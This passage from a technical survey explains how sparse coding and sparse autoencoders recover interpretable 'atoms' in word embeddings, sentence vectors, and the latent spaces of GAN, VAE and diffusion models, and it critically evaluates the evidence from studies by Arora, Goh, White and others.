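The choice of coordinates probably explains much of the disagreement. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 coordinates with the highest variance in each set of vectors, while Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 at random. Subramanian and colleagues also ran Faruqui and colleagues' method with 1,000 coordinates instead of 3,000. The original coordinates did little better than guessing when drawn at random, as expected from the rotation argument.

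Subramanian and colleagues' method was a sparse autoencoder. It passes each word vector through 1,000 hidden units and then tries to rebuild the vector from their activations. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers, adds a constant, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- the squared error of the rebuilt vector;
- a penalty on any unit whose average activation over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15;
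- a penalty of z(1 − z) on each activation z, which is largest at 0.5 and vanishes at 0 and 1.

Without the last term, a unit could satisfy the limit on its average by having an activation of 0.15 for every word, which would not be sparse. Even with that term, an average activation of 0.15 allows about 150 fully active units per word. A trained autoencoder computes a word's weights in one pass through the hidden layer, whereas k-SVD has to search for them. Researchers later used similar autoencoders on language models.

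Part of the large improvement in word intrusion may be due to tuning. Subramanian and colleagues chose the settings for their own method using an automatic measure of coherence known to correlate with human judgements, but used the recommended settings for the older method. The new vectors were more useful than the originals on six of seven tasks for GloVe, but on only three of seven for word2vec. Using 2,000 or more units made the coordinates even more readable but severely reduced performance on the tasks.

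### The vector for "tie" as a weighted average

These experiments did not explain why word vectors should be sums of a few atoms. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) gave a reason based on words with several meanings. Deerwester and colleagues had remarked in 1990 that a word like "bank" is represented by a weighted average of its meanings. Arora and colleagues derived a version of this for modern word vectors and used sparse coding to try to recover the separate meanings.

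Suppose someone marks every "tie" in a corpus as clothing (tie1) or a drawn match (tie2), then trains a separate vector for each. The claim is that the ordinary vector for "tie" is approximately the average of these two, weighted by how often each sense occurs.

The argument starts from a random-walk model of text. At each point in a text, a vector c represents what the text is about, and it drifts slowly as the text goes on. The probability of writing word w at that point is

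$$\Pr[w \mid c] = \frac{\exp(c\cdot v_w)}{Z_c}$$

where Z_c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Words whose vectors point in a similar direction to c are the most likely. Arora and colleagues assume that c follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and that Z_c depends only on the length of c. The second assumption is reasonable if the word vectors are spread fairly evenly over all directions. The proof then has four steps:

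1. Suppose we know only that a passage contains w. The expected value of c is then (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹v_w, where I is the identity matrix. This is a linear function of the word's vector.
2. Suppose instead that we know all n words in the passage. The expected value of c is then (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ times the sum of their vectors.
3. Averaging the second quantity over all passages that contain w must give the first. Rearranging gives v_w ≈ A u_w. Here u_w is found by averaging the word vectors in each passage that contains w, and then averaging over those passages. The matrix A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ is the same for every word.
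4. The passages that contain "tie" are those about clothing together with those about matches. So u for "tie" is the weighted average of u for tie1 and u for tie2. Multiplying by A preserves weighted averages, so the same holds for the word vectors.

If the two senses occur f₁ and f₂ times, the result is

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{tie1}} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{tie2}}$$

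For example, suppose 70% of the occurrences of "tie" are about clothing and 30% are about matches, and the sense vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The word's vector is then 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3). The table compares this with two other splits.

| Clothing / match | Vector for "tie" | Cosine with clothing sense | Cosine with match sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
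| 70 / 30 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 90 / 10 | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a 90/10 split, a list of nearest neighbours would probably contain nothing about football. But subtracting 0.9 times the clothing vector leaves (0, 0.1), which points exactly towards the match sense. The greedy step of sparse coding does a similar subtraction, so it can find senses missing from a neighbour list if the remainder is larger than the noise.

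### How accurate the weighted average is

The model ignores word order and grammar, and it gives each word the same vector whether it is the target word or part of the context, an assumption that Allen and Hospedales criticised in an earlier proof. Arora and colleagues therefore checked the result of step 3 directly. They fitted A on two thirds of the vocabulary, using paragraphs from Wikipedia, and predicted the GloVe vectors of the remaining words from their contexts. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine of 0.94 to 0.96. Without A, the context averages had a cosine of about 0.58 with the GloVe vectors.

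The matrix A is needed mainly because common words like "the" occur in every context. These words lie mostly along the directions in which c varies most, and A shrinks those directions relative to the others. When Arora and colleagues clustered passages containing "access", the words nearest to the centre of one cluster were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After they multiplied the centre by A, the nearest words were "access", "accessible", "allowing" and "provide".

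Step 4 can't be exact for vectors whose dot products reproduce PMI, as skip-gram's approximately do, because PMI involves a logarithm. Suppose "shoe" is ten times as likely as chance near the clothing sense of "tie" and no more likely than chance near the match sense. Its PMI is log 10 = 2.30 with the clothing sense and 0 with the match sense, so the 70/30 average is 1.61, but its actual PMI with "tie" is log(0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1) = 1.99. For a word that is equally typical of the match sense, the average is 0.69 and the actual value is 1.31. Each sense therefore affects the PMI more than its share of the occurrences suggests, especially the rarer one.

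Arora and colleagues tested the weighted average with pseudowords. They chose random pairs of words and replaced every occurrence of either word with a single made-up word, which therefore had two known "senses". They trained a vector for each pseudoword, keeping the vectors of unaffected words fixed, and compared it with the weighted average of the two original vectors. SN in the table is their own embedding method.

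| Pairs replaced | Cosine, GloVe | Cosine, SN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 30,000 | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The last row is impressive because 30,000 pairs make up about 90% of the vocabulary. At that point most of a pseudoword's neighbours are pseudowords too, so the original vectors are no longer a reliable standard.

The high cosines are weaker evidence about the weights, though. Some words are thousands of times as common as others, so in many random pairs one word must account for nearly all the occurrences. In the 90/10 row of the earlier table, the more frequent sense alone has a cosine of 0.99 with the mixture, so a prediction that ignored the rarer word would also do very well. Pairs of equally common words would be a harder test.

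A second test used real word senses from WordNet, a lexical database that gives a definition and example sentences for each sense of a word. Arora and colleagues turned the text for each sense into a vector, then measured the cosine between the word's own vector and the span of its sense vectors, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The average cosine was 0.72 for GloVe and 0.73 for skip-gram. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.1 with the span of three others.

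That result rules out chance but little else. The test allows any weights, including negative ones, so it cannot show whether frequency determines them. A word whose vector was close to one of its senses and unrelated to the rest would also pass. Comparing the fit from the span of all the senses with the fit from the best single sense would show whether the other senses contribute.

### About 2,000 atoms of discourse

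We can't find the senses of "tie" just by knowing that its vector is a weighted average, since infinitely many sets of vectors have (0.7, 0.3) as their average. Arora and colleagues therefore considered all words together. A dictionary much smaller than the vocabulary forces words to share atoms, so a "clothing" atom can help to describe "shoe" and "jacket" as well as "tie". They ran k-SVD on 300-dimensional vectors trained on Wikipedia, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five atoms per word. They called the atoms "atoms of discourse" because each should correspond to something a text can be about.

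They interpreted an atom by listing the words nearest to it. One atom was near "instagram", "twitter" and "facebook", another near "membrane", "mitochondria" and "cytosol", and a third near "orchestra", "philharmonic" and "conductor". The table gives the five atoms for "tie" and for "spring", with the first three words on each list.

| Atoms for "tie" | Atoms for "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
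| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
| scoreline, goalless, equaliser | flower, flowers, flowering |
| wires, cables, wiring | creek, brook, river |
| operatic, soprano, mezzo | humid, winters, summers |

k-SVD separated clothing, football and cables using only a list of word vectors. But the atoms don't match dictionary senses. Two of the atoms for "tie" are about sport, and three of those for "spring" are about the season (its months, its flowers and its weather). No atom for "tie" is clearly about tying a knot. The opera atom is wrong, and Arora and colleagues say that the algorithm often makes a mistake in the last atom or two.

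The limit of five is one cause of such mistakes. A word with one meaning, like "mitochondria", may get five atoms just as "tie" does, so the number of atoms does not measure how many senses a word has. Arora and colleagues tried varying the limit, for example with the word's frequency, but a fixed limit of five worked just as well. Raising the limit produced more senses but also more atoms unrelated to the word. A word vector's limited length is divided among its atoms, and the smallest weights are hard to distinguish from noise.

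They had a better reason for the number of atoms, which came from running k-SVD several times from different random starting points. A large fraction of the atoms in one run had a very close counterpart in another. When they combined two dictionaries and merged the duplicates, the result was hardly larger than either one. This suggests that the atoms are a stable property of those word vectors.

It doesn't show that the atoms would recur if someone trained the word vectors again. Rotation alone would not prevent this, because rotating all the word vectors rotates the atoms with them and leaves every weight the same. In this respect, atoms are much better candidates for meaning than raw coordinates. But stretching the space changes which errors count as large, and so can change the atoms.

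About 100 atoms (5%) appeared to be meaningless. Arora and colleagues excluded them because they either had no words close to them or were used by a great many words. The researchers suspect that such atoms absorb effects of grammar and very common words, which the random-walk model doesn't cover. Excluding them by a stated rule is reasonable, but the other 95% were checked only by that rule and an informal reading of the words nearest them. An atom whose nearest words are "scoreline", "goalless" and "equaliser", for example, could be labelled either "football" or "match reports".

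### The police lineup

Arora and colleagues tested whether atoms help to identify a word's senses, with a task they called a police lineup. College students described 704 WordNet senses of 200 words, using eight related words for each sense. One sense of "bat", for example, became "navigate nocturnal mouse wing cave sonic fly dark". Each person or program taking the test received a word and 20 of these descriptions, and had to pick out the ones that described senses of that word. On average, 3.5 of the 20 were correct, and the rest came from other words.

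When the program picked four descriptions per word, 65% of its choices were right (precision), and it found 75% of the real senses (recall). Random choices would get about 18% precision and 20% recall. Non-native speakers in graduate school who had used or studied English for seven to ten years performed about as well as the program.

The atoms account for only part of the program's performance. WordNet has far more senses than there are atoms, so the program scored each description by adding its similarity to one of the word's atoms and its similarity to the word's own vector. It also subtracted a correction for descriptions that are similar to everything. Running the program on the word vector alone would show how much the atoms add. With GloVe vectors, precision was 2.3 points lower and recall 5.8 points lower.

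Arora and colleagues' method was competitive on established tests but not clearly better than others. One test measures how well a program groups passages by the sense in which they use a word. With five groups, the method scored higher than the best rival on one of the two standard measures (46.4 against 44.1) and lower on the other (11.5 against 14.5). On a test of similarity between words in context, its ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with human ratings, compared with 0.62 for plain skip-gram vectors and 0.66 for a method that learned separate sense vectors from the original text.

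It is hard to say whether these atoms are more readable than the coordinates of Subramanian and colleagues. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve studies from 1989 to 2024 that looked for interpretable codes in embeddings or network activations. Four used word intrusion, and only Arora and colleagues used the lineup. Word intrusion tests whether an atom's top words belong together, while the lineup tests whether a word has been given the right atoms. An atom can pass either test and fail the other. For example, the opera atom would do well on word intrusion because its words plainly belong together, but it is the wrong atom for "tie".

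### Naming atoms and checking the names

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, objected to giving every word the same number of atoms, so they let the number vary. They learned 1,000 atoms for GloVe vectors and allowed only positive weights. The vector for "apple" was mainly a mixture of atoms for technology, fruit, dessert and organism.

Zhang and colleagues also named atoms more systematically. For each atom, they weighted words by their frequency and took the top words that together made up 20% of the atom's total use. This usually gave around 100 words, far more than the ten neighbours people usually read. They could identify more than 90% of the atoms, and some of the rest seemed to collect rare words regardless of meaning. But they chose the names themselves and did not measure whether other people would agree.

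"King" unexpectedly had a large weight on an atom whose top words were "mattress", "pillow" and "bed", probably because these GloVe vectors were trained on a crawl of the web, where shops sell king-size beds. In vectors trained only on Wikipedia, "king" lacked the bedding atom. Zhang and colleagues then counted words in Wikipedia and found that "king" occurs with the top words of the "royal" atom more than 30 times as often as with those of the bedding atom. The name agreed with this evidence from outside the embedding, which is rare in this literature.

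Zhang and colleagues also added atoms to word vectors or subtracted them. "King" plus four times the "female" atom was nearest to "queen", "hospital" plus four times "vehicle" was nearest to "ambulance", and "kindle" minus four times "book" was nearest to "ipad". They multiplied the atoms by four because word vectors had an average length of about 7.2 and atoms a length of 1. These examples suggest that atoms can act as offsets, but they give only eight examples and no overall success rate.

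A larger experiment used groups of related atoms to filter the answers to word analogies. To complete "man is to woman as king is to what?", the answer had to score higher on the "female" group than the male words in that part of the test did. GloVe's accuracy on the Google set rose from 72.7% to 78.0%. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the filter uses the test's own lists of male and female words, which the ordinary method does not use. The improvement does show that the atoms carry information about the relations that a single noisy offset does not capture.

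*Word Equations* (2020) uses words and grammatical labels as the atoms, so they don't need to be named afterwards. It expresses "carbon" as 0.79 × "nitrogen" − 0.38 × capitalization + 0.30 × "fossil", plus 17 smaller terms. Readers still have to guess what an atom represents in a given equation. Here, "nitrogen" presumably stands for "chemical element". The equation for "reefs" includes sensible terms such as "islands" and "rocks", but also small negative amounts of "demon" and "witches".

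Sentence embeddings provide the clearest evidence on how far an atom's name can be trusted. In *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings*, Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues (2018) trained a network to compress each sentence into 500 numbers and rebuild it, then used k-SVD to describe the resulting vectors with 2,000 atoms. They measured the similarity among an atom's top ten sentences and among ten chosen at random from all the sentences that use the atom. The table shows the results with 15 atoms per sentence. Scores closer to zero mean greater similarity.

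| Sentences compared | Photo captions | Film dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | −3.12 | −2.06 |
| Top ten for an original coordinate | −3.00 | −1.85 |
| Top ten for an atom | −2.86 | −1.88 |
| Ten random users of an atom | −3.06 | −1.98 |

Sparse coding made the top sentences more alike for captions, but not for film dialogue. In both datasets, randomly chosen sentences with nonzero weights on the same atom were only slightly more alike than sentences with nothing in common. Some of these weights are small or negative, so the sentences need not share the atom's meaning. A name based on an atom's top ten sentences will therefore often be wrong for other sentences with nonzero weights.

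## Arithmetic and sparse coding on the latent vectors of image models

Researchers can check an atom's name by reading more of the sentences that use it. With a network that generates images, they can check more directly by adding the atom, or any other direction, to the network's internal vector, generating an image from the result, and looking at what has changed.

### How a generator turns 100 numbers into a face

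Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on about 350,000 faces cropped from web photographs. A GAN is a pair of networks trained together. The discriminator learns to tell generated pictures from real ones, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. To make a face, the generator takes 100 random numbers, which form the latent vector. Its first layer turns them into a small grid with many values at each position, and four more layers enlarge the grid into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels.

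Nobody decides what each of the 100 numbers in a latent vector should control. But every vector produces a picture, so a researcher can explore the space by changing the vector in small steps. Radford and colleagues did this with a generator trained on pictures of bedrooms. Every vector they tried between two random ones produced a plausible bedroom, and in one sequence a room without a window gradually gained a giant one. If the network had memorised its training pictures, the sequence would probably have jumped from one room to another.

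### Smiling woman minus neutral woman plus neutral man

Radford and colleagues then tried the vector-offset method on faces. They averaged the latent vectors of three generated pictures of smiling women, and did the same for women and men with neutral expressions. From the vector *smiling woman* minus *neutral woman* plus *neutral man*, the generator produced a smiling man. The same arithmetic on the pixels produced only a noisy overlap of faces, because the faces don't line up.

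The calculation has an advantage over word arithmetic because the generator turns any vector it receives into an image, so there is no vocabulary to search and no need to exclude the words used in the analogy. If the offset had been too weak, the picture would have shown a man who wasn't smiling.

With a single picture per concept, the results were unstable. Radford and colleagues don't explain why, but the length of the vectors is a likely reason. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, points out that a vector of 100 independent standard normal numbers nearly always has a length close to 10. Most of that length is peculiar to the individual face. Adding or subtracting three such vectors gives a length of about 10√3, or 17, far outside the range of vectors the generator handled in training. Averaging n vectors per concept shrinks the individual parts, so their combined length in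 the result is about

$$10\sqrt{3/n}$$

With n = 3, this is exactly 10. Radford and colleagues drew their numbers from a uniform distribution, which changes the lengths but not their ratio.

Averaging also reduces noise in the offset. Suppose the smile is a component of length 4, which averaging doesn't shrink, and everything else in the vectors is individual variation. The table shows the effect of the number of pictures.

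| Pictures per concept | Length of the result | Cosine of the offset with the smile direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 0.94 |

Averaging three pictures per concept gives a vector of roughly normal length, but the offset still consists mostly of accidental differences between six women. The offset becomes nearly pure with a hundred pictures, but the averaging also removes nearly everything individual about the man, so the resulting vector is much too short. Both problems can be avoided by averaging many examples for the offset and adding it to the vector of one particular face.

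Radford and colleagues also made a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right. They report that adding different amounts of it to the vectors of new, random faces reliably turned the heads. Because these faces were not used to make the vector, the result is better evidence of a general direction than the single smiling-man example.

### The smile vector and correlated attributes

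White made his smile vector from labelled photographs instead of a few chosen examples. He used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as smiling, eyeglasses and blond hair. To find each photograph's latent vector, he needed a model with an encoder, such as a variational autoencoder. The encoder compresses a picture into a latent vector, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from it. Following Larsen and colleagues, White subtracted the average latent vector of photographs of unsmiling people from the average for photographs of smiling people.

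He set up an online service that added smiles to photographs or removed them, and its results revealed a problem. Removing a smile also made the face look more masculine. The labels explain why:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 17% | 31% | 48% |
| Not smiling | 25% | 27% | 52% |

By these figures, 40% of the men and 53% of the women are smiling. (White's caption says 42% and 58%, which are the shares of men and women in the dataset.) Men therefore make up 17/48 = 35% of the smiling group but 25/52 = 48% of the other one. If latent vectors are roughly sums of attributes, with s for the effect of smiling and m for the difference between men and women, the smile vector is

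$$s + (0.35 - 0.48)\,m = s - 0.13\,m$$

Adding the smile vector moves a face 13% of the way from male to female, and subtracting it moves the face the other way. The contamination is much worse for open mouths, which appear in 75% of the smiling pictures and 23% of the others, so the smile vector contains about half of an "open mouth" vector.

White corrected this by duplicating pictures to balance the attributes. With men equally common in both groups, the m terms canceled, and removing a smile no longer added masculine features. Balancing also let White adjust smiling and an open mouth independently, although the two often occur together in life as well as in the dataset.

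Balancing works only for attributes that somebody has labelled. White also made a vector from CelebA's "blurry" label and subtracted it to sharpen the decoder's soft pictures. The pictures became sharper but also brighter, apparently because the labellers were more likely to call dark photographs blurry. CelebA has no label for brightness, so he couldn't balance it. He instead blurred a large set of photographs with a filter, encoded both versions, and subtracted one average from the other. Each photograph appears in both groups, so gender, brightness and everything else the filter doesn't change cancel out. The resulting vector sharpened pictures without brightening them. No such filter exists for attributes like a smile, so most attribute vectors depend on whatever the photographs in each labelled group have in common.

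### What a changed picture can and can't establish

Watching a face change is stronger evidence than reading a list of neighbours, because the network itself uses the direction to produce the image. A neighbour list shows which words are closest to the result of the researcher's calculation, while a generated picture shows how the direction affects the output, including effects that nobody was looking for. White had no reason to test his smile vector for gender, but the masculine faces were easy to see in the generated images.

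The latent vector is the generator's only input, so nearly every direction in it must change the picture. People can name many kinds of change, just as they could name what the top images for random directions in a classifier had in common. Radford and colleagues compared their discriminator's trained features with random ones, which responded to nothing recognisable, but neither they nor White report a similar comparison for latent directions. Such a test could show people the effects of the smile vector and of random vectors of the same length without saying which is which.

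A direction that produces a smile may be bad at detecting one. White classified photographs using the dot product of their latent vectors with an attribute vector. For smiling, this was right 87% of the time with a variational autoencoder but only 68% of the time with a GAN that had an encoder. Always answering "not smiling" would be right 52% of the time. Yet White used pictures from the same GAN to illustrate how a face changes along the smile vector. The GAN's encoder may be inaccurate, or the attribute vector may work poorly as a set of classifier weights because it is a difference between averages, which is a different kind of object.

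The two models averaged 86% and 84% accuracy over all 40 attributes, close to the 87% of a network trained on the labels. These averages overstate how well the method works, because some attributes are rare. Both models scored 98% for baldness, but always answering "no" would presumably do about as well.

Radford and colleagues also intervened on the generator's internal activations. They drew boxes by hand around 52 windows in 150 generated bedrooms and trained a linear classifier to predict, from the activations of a late layer, whether a position was inside a window. They then switched off all 200 feature maps (each being one unit's activations at every position in the picture) with a positive weight in the classifier. In new bedrooms, most of the windows disappeared, and doors or mirrors sometimes replaced them. The rest of the room stayed roughly the same, though picture quality fell.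 This is good evidence that those maps help to draw windows, but switching off 200 other maps would have shown how much of the effect is specific to them.

### From a smile vector to a sum of atoms

A smile vector and a turn vector each describe one property, which the researcher has to think of first. In *Decoding The Thought Vector* (2016), Gabriel Goh asked what the whole latent vector is made of. "Thought vector" is Geoffrey Hinton's name for the vector that an encoder passes to a decoder.

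Goh began with White's result. He reported that a decoder given only a smile vector produces a generic, vaguely feminine face with an exaggerated, toothy grin, set against a grey background. He took the grey as a sign that the vector does not affect background colour. The feminine look fits White's finding, since about 65% of the smiling people in CelebA are women.

Goh reasoned that if one direction can mean "smile" and another "sunglasses", perhaps the latent vector is just a sum of such directions. The vector for a man with short hair and sunglasses would be roughly *man* + *short hair* + *sunglasses*, each with its own weight. As in sparse coding, each latent vector would be a weighted sum of only a few of these directions, or atoms. Goh compared this to a system of tags, where the full list may be very long but each picture has only a few tags, and which tags it has matters more than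 their exact weights.

The atoms in a sum of vectors can be recovered if they are at right angles to one another, because the dot product of the sum with an atom then gives that atom's weight. A sum of ordinary numbers can't be separated this way, since 7 could be 3 + 4 or 2 + 5. But a space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles. Goh's point was that sparsity relaxes this limit. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a dot product of about ±0.03. If ten atoms with a weight of 1 are present, the dot product of the sum with one of them is about 1 ± 0.1, and with an absent atom it is about 0 ± 0.1. These are easy to tell apart even when the list contains 10,000 atoms. With 500 atoms present, the error grows to about 0.7 and the method fails.

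Arora and colleagues had already found atoms of this kind in word vectors. Goh proposed finding them in deep networks by running the training data through the encoder and then applying k-SVD to the resulting latent vectors. The network needs no special training.

### Atoms for faces

Goh first applied sparse coding to a variational autoencoder trained on CelebA, allowing each atom a positive or negative weight. To see what the atoms contribute, he rebuilt a face one atom at a time, starting with the most important, and decoded the sum at each step. The first few atoms produced a generic face, and later ones added the details that make a person recognisable. For some of the more generic faces, very few atoms were enough.

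He named the atoms by adding them to existing faces. As he had expected, some controlled the angle of the head, facial hair, accessories, lighting or expression. Others changed the shape of the face, and a surprising number changed the forehead and hair. He also looked at the training photographs with a large weight on a particular atom, and found faces lit strongly from the front, people in sunglasses, and "fans of heavy metal music". The last label relied heavily on his own interpretation, since nothing in the training data was about music.

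These atoms have a clear advantage over White's vectors because they require no labels, but correlated attributes are still a problem. k-SVD looks for a set of atoms that can describe many vectors using only a few atoms for each. If smiling and an open mouth usually occur together, one atom for both can replace two separate ones, and there are no labels to show that it mixes two attributes.

Goh judged the atoms and the rebuilt faces by eye. He did not compare them with a dictionary of random directions or with principal components, which can also rebuild a face from coarse to fine. The gradual improvement is therefore weak evidence for sparse structure specifically, and the effect of adding a single atom is more informative.

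### What the atoms revealed about bad captions

Goh's second network was NeuralTalk2, which writes captions for photographs. An image classifier turns the photograph into a latent vector, and a recurrent network turns the vector into a sentence. Goh found that a surprisingly small dictionary, with very few atoms per picture, was enough to represent the latent vectors. He named each atom by looking at other photographs that use it. To interpret a vector, he sampled several captions from it and merged them into a tree, in which each path is a possible sentence and thicker branches are more probable.

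The table shows four of his examples.

| Photograph | Caption | Atoms |
|---|---|---|
| A woman holding a dog in a kitchen | "a woman is holding a cat in a kitchen" | dog; holding a cat; woman and cake; woman at a counter |
| People with umbrellas | "a couple of people walking down a street holding umbrellas" | black-and-white photo; people with umbrellas |
| Computer equipment and Lego figures | "a group of four different types of computer equipment" | keyboard; skateboarder |
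| A man in a tie with a knife | "a man in a suit and tie standing in a room" | tie; scissors |

The last two captions each leave out the strangest thing in the photograph, and Goh used the atoms to find where in the network it was lost. The third photograph's vector contains an atom for skateboarders, which he interpreted as the Lego figures, and the fourth contains an atom for scissors, which are similar to a knife. So the first half of the network had apparently detected both objects, and the second half failed to combine them with the rest of the scene. The first caption fits this explanation too, because the vector includes an atom for "dog" but the caption matches the atom for "holding a cat".

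This diagnosis is useful, and a list of the vector's nearest neighbours would not have provided it, but it depends on some generous reading. Goh knew what was in each photograph, and he counted an unexpected atom as a detection when something in the picture resembled it. For the second photograph, he set aside two atoms with small weights as misclassifications. A sharper test would be to subtract the keyboard atom and see whether the caption then mentions a skateboarder or a toy, but he doesn't report doing this.

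Goh found the same failure when he mixed the vectors of two unrelated sentences. As their weights changed, the output usually switched abruptly from one sentence to the other instead of blending them. He also added an atom for "statue" to others, hoping for a statue of a man riding a snowboard, and got "a statue of a man riding a horse". He called this a kind of common sense, since the network had presumably never seen a statue on a snowboard, but said it limits the network's creativity.

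The statue example also shows that an atom's name may not describe its effect in every picture. Even if the latent vector is a plain sum of atoms, the decoder is nonlinear, so an atom's effect depends on which other atoms are present. An atom may be correctly named "snowboard" for most pictures but have no effect when combined with the "statue" atom.

Some atoms modified other words instead of naming things. One added "a group of", and a similar one seemed to count up to four. The counting atom also turned "airplanes" into "knives", and Goh wrote that he did not understand why. An atom learned from pictures of several similar objects may also encode other things those pictures have in common, as the smile vector encoded gender, but the captions alone are not enough to tell.

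Unlike the face atoms, the caption atoms had almost no meaningful negative weights. Goh attributed this to the function that sets negative activations to zero just before the latent vector. Since the vectors contain no negative numbers, atoms can mostly only add to one another. Removing a smile makes sense in the face model, but the caption model has no obvious equivalent.

### The questions Goh left, and a test on sentences

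Goh ended by asking whether the sparse structure comes from the data or from features of the network, such as setting negative numbers to zero. He also asked whether it exists in every layer or only at the narrow point between an encoder and a decoder, and whether a sparse sum is how the network really represents the data or only a good approximation. He wondered too how the decoder reads the sum, and mentioned a hypothesis by Gregor and colleagues that a decoder may carry out one step of a sparse coding algorithm. Researchers could test this by comparing the decoder's activations with the atoms.

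Trifonov and colleagues took up Goh's idea in their work on sentence vectors, and replaced his inspection by eye with a similarity score for each atom's top ten sentences. They also varied how many of the 2,000 atoms each sentence could use. The table shows the scores for photo captions, where closer to zero again means more similar:

| Atoms per sentence | Similarity of the top ten |
|---|---|
| 15 | −2.86 |
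| 20 | −2.88 |
| 50 | −3.03 |
| 100 | −3.08 |
| None (original coordinates) | −3.00 |

When each sentence used 50 or more atoms, the atoms were harder to interpret than the original coordinates, so sparse coding alone is not enough to make them interpretable. The atoms became more coherent than the coordinates only when each sentence used less than about 1% or 2% of them.

The score can miss obvious patterns because it ignores very common words. One unit's top sentences all began with "there is a", yet it scored −3.47, worse than random sentences at −3.12.

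Sparse codes were also less useful than the original vectors for judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A simple classifier's accuracy fell from 75.5% with the originals to 59.7% with 15 atoms per sentence and 56.4% with 100. Missing information may not fully explain the lower accuracy, since 100 atoms should describe the vectors better than 15. Some of the drop may come from the difficulty of using 2,000 mostly empty inputs. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that the atoms are the "real" content of the vector.

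Trifonov and colleagues also tried building sparsity into the network. During training, they kept only the 15 largest numbers in each sentence vector and set the rest to zero, so the decoder had to learn to work with a sparse code. Accuracy on the same test was 72.5%, and for film dialogue the top sentences were more alike than with k-SVD (−1.76 against −1.88). But the network reconstructed sentences less exactly, turning "two cars" into "two buses", for example.

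Other researchers have since found sparse structure outside the bottleneck between an encoder and a decoder. In *Finding monosemantic subspaces and human compatible interpretations in vision transformers*, Valentin, Sindhwan and colleagues applied an improved k-SVD to vision transformers and report that it separates concepts there too. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders on models that place images and text in a shared space. They found a small, stable dictionary in which most concepts belong to images alone or to text alone, with links between the two. These results make it unlikely that Goh's atoms were peculiar to two networks, but they don't settle whether the networks compute with these sparse descriptions.

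### Smile directions in diffusion models

Many current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. They have no single latent vector like a GAN's, so researchers look for directions in their internal activations or in the prompt's embedding.

White's problem also appears in diffusion models. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) took a smile direction that an existing method, Asyrp, had learned for a diffusion model and applied it with increasing strength. The smile grew, but the person's identity, hairstyle and gender also changed. The researchers propose that such a direction is a sparse sum of more basic directions, some unrelated to smiling. This applies Goh's conjecture to the edit instead of the picture, and it explains why a small edit can look clean while a large one doesn't, because all the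 parts grow together and the unwanted ones eventually become visible.

To separate the parts, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and used 1,000 photographs per concept to find which of its units matter for a concept such as a smile. They then edited using only those units. They measured the result with classifiers for many facial attributes and divided the change in the target attribute by the average change in the others.

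| Attribute | No edit, only rebuilding | Asyrp | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.68 | 3.20 | 4.47 |
| Beard | 0.76 | 1.74 | 2.16 |
| Young | 0.77 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Big nose | 0.21 | 0.94 | 1.06 |

The sparse version did better on every attribute, though the scores varied a lot from picture to picture. It also preserved identity better when adding a smile, with a face-recognition similarity of 0.57 between the original and edited pictures, compared with 0.24 for Asyrp. The last row is less encouraging, because a ratio of about 1 means that the nose classifier's output changed no more than the average unrelated classifier's.

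An average over many attributes can also hide the kind of contamination that White found. Suppose an edit changes a person's apparent gender as much as their smile and leaves 38 other attributes alone. The average change in the 39 non-target attributes is only 1/39 of the change in the smile, so the edit would get an excellent score of 39. Reporting the largest side effect next to the average would reveal the change in gender.

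In text-guided models, the simplest direction is the difference between the embeddings of two prompts. *Attribute Token Arithmetic* (2026) says this difference is not enough to capture both the general and the specific concepts in an image, and learns directions from individual images instead.

### Finding directions without naming them first

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) also found directions first and named them later, as Goh had. In *ELROND*, they studied how pictures from a single prompt can vary. For example, "an image of an elf" may produce a Christmas helper or an armoured warrior, depending only on the random noise. They generated 10,000 pictures per prompt and took pairs of them. For each pair, they calculated how the embedding of the word "elf" would have to change to move the model's output from the first picture towards the second. They then used principal components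 or a sparse autoencoder to find the main directions in these 10,000 changes.

They checked the method on a small model whose true directions they knew, which is not possible with real faces. The model drew squares, triangles and circles with controllable properties such as size, colour and position. The table compares the recovered directions with the true ones. Recall is the share of the true space that the method found, and precision is the share of what it found that belongs to the true space.

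| Shape | True number of dimensions | Estimated number | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

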